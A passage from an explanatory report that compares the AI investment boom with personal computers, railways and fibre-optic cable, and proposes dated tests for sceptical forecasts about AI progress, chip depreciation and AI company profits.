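| Personal computers (defenders) | Doubts about early versions faded as the machines improved | Most of the early makers disappeared |
| American videotex (sceptics) | Providers lost heavily | Customers already pay $27 billion a quarter for two companies' AI |
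| Railways (sceptics) | Investors commit huge sums before seeing what the last ones earn | Revenue shows up within months, not years |
| Fibre-optic cable ("productive bubble") | Capacity may outlast its first owners | Cable stays useful for decades, and chips may not |

The history of the personal computer is much better evidence for AI as a technology than for any one AI company. Poor performance and high unit cost, two objections that faded in earlier cases, are fading for AI too, and people plainly want it. The objection that a rival is better remains serious for investors, because an AI company's rival is usually another AI company. Forlini reports that new models from Google and Amazon were well received in November and December, while early testers disliked OpenAI's.

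Fibre-optic cable is the weakest comparison for defenders of AI spending. If chips last three to five years, whoever takes over a bankrupt company gets lasting use of its buildings and power connections, but only brief use of the chips, its most expensive equipment. The buildings are useful only with electricity, and Sterling describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses because there is no power for it yet.

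Annualised revenue poses a risk similar to that of the cable boom's inflated traffic figures. It extends a short period's sales over a year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does this. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that the $50 billion OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, describes Wall Street debating whether October's warnings were another false alarm. Warnings from sceptics who have repeatedly raised false alarms do deserve less weight, but British railway investors in the 1840s lost money by dismissing warnings for this reason.

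### What would settle each verdict

Both sides could agree now on tests like these:

| Sceptical verdict | It is wrong if | It is right if | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not replace AI researchers by the end of 2027 | A leading company lets AI choose and run its research and stops recruiting people for it | Companies still compete to hire researchers | End of 2027 |
| AI will not match people generally by 2030 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the 2022 tournament named as judge, says it has | He does not | 2030 |
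| Chips lose their value too fast | Chips bought in 2025 still earn more than they cost to run in 2030 | Owners write them off after about three years | 2028 to 2030 |
| AI companies will not earn back their spending | They make operating profits without adjustments and pay for what they have ordered | They renegotiate orders, default, or keep raising money to cover losses | End of 2029 |

In 2022 superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. Relying on one man's opinion is odd, but it leaves little room for argument about the result. The 2027 forecast needs more care because it assumes no deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies slow development substantially, the forecast should go unscored, as the Super Collider did. If a company merely misses its targets and calls the delay caution, the forecast should still be scored.

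The next major evidence on spending should come in 2027, when OpenAI plans to sell shares and will have to publish full accounts. The verdict also depends on whose money is at stake. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 needs years of rapid growth, while a lender to Oracle needs only that Oracle keeps paying its debts. Price cuts that hurt both the shareholder and the lender can benefit customers. *The boom* reports a St. Louis Fed finding that AI-related spending supplied 39% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, so a collapse would also hurt people who own none of these shares.
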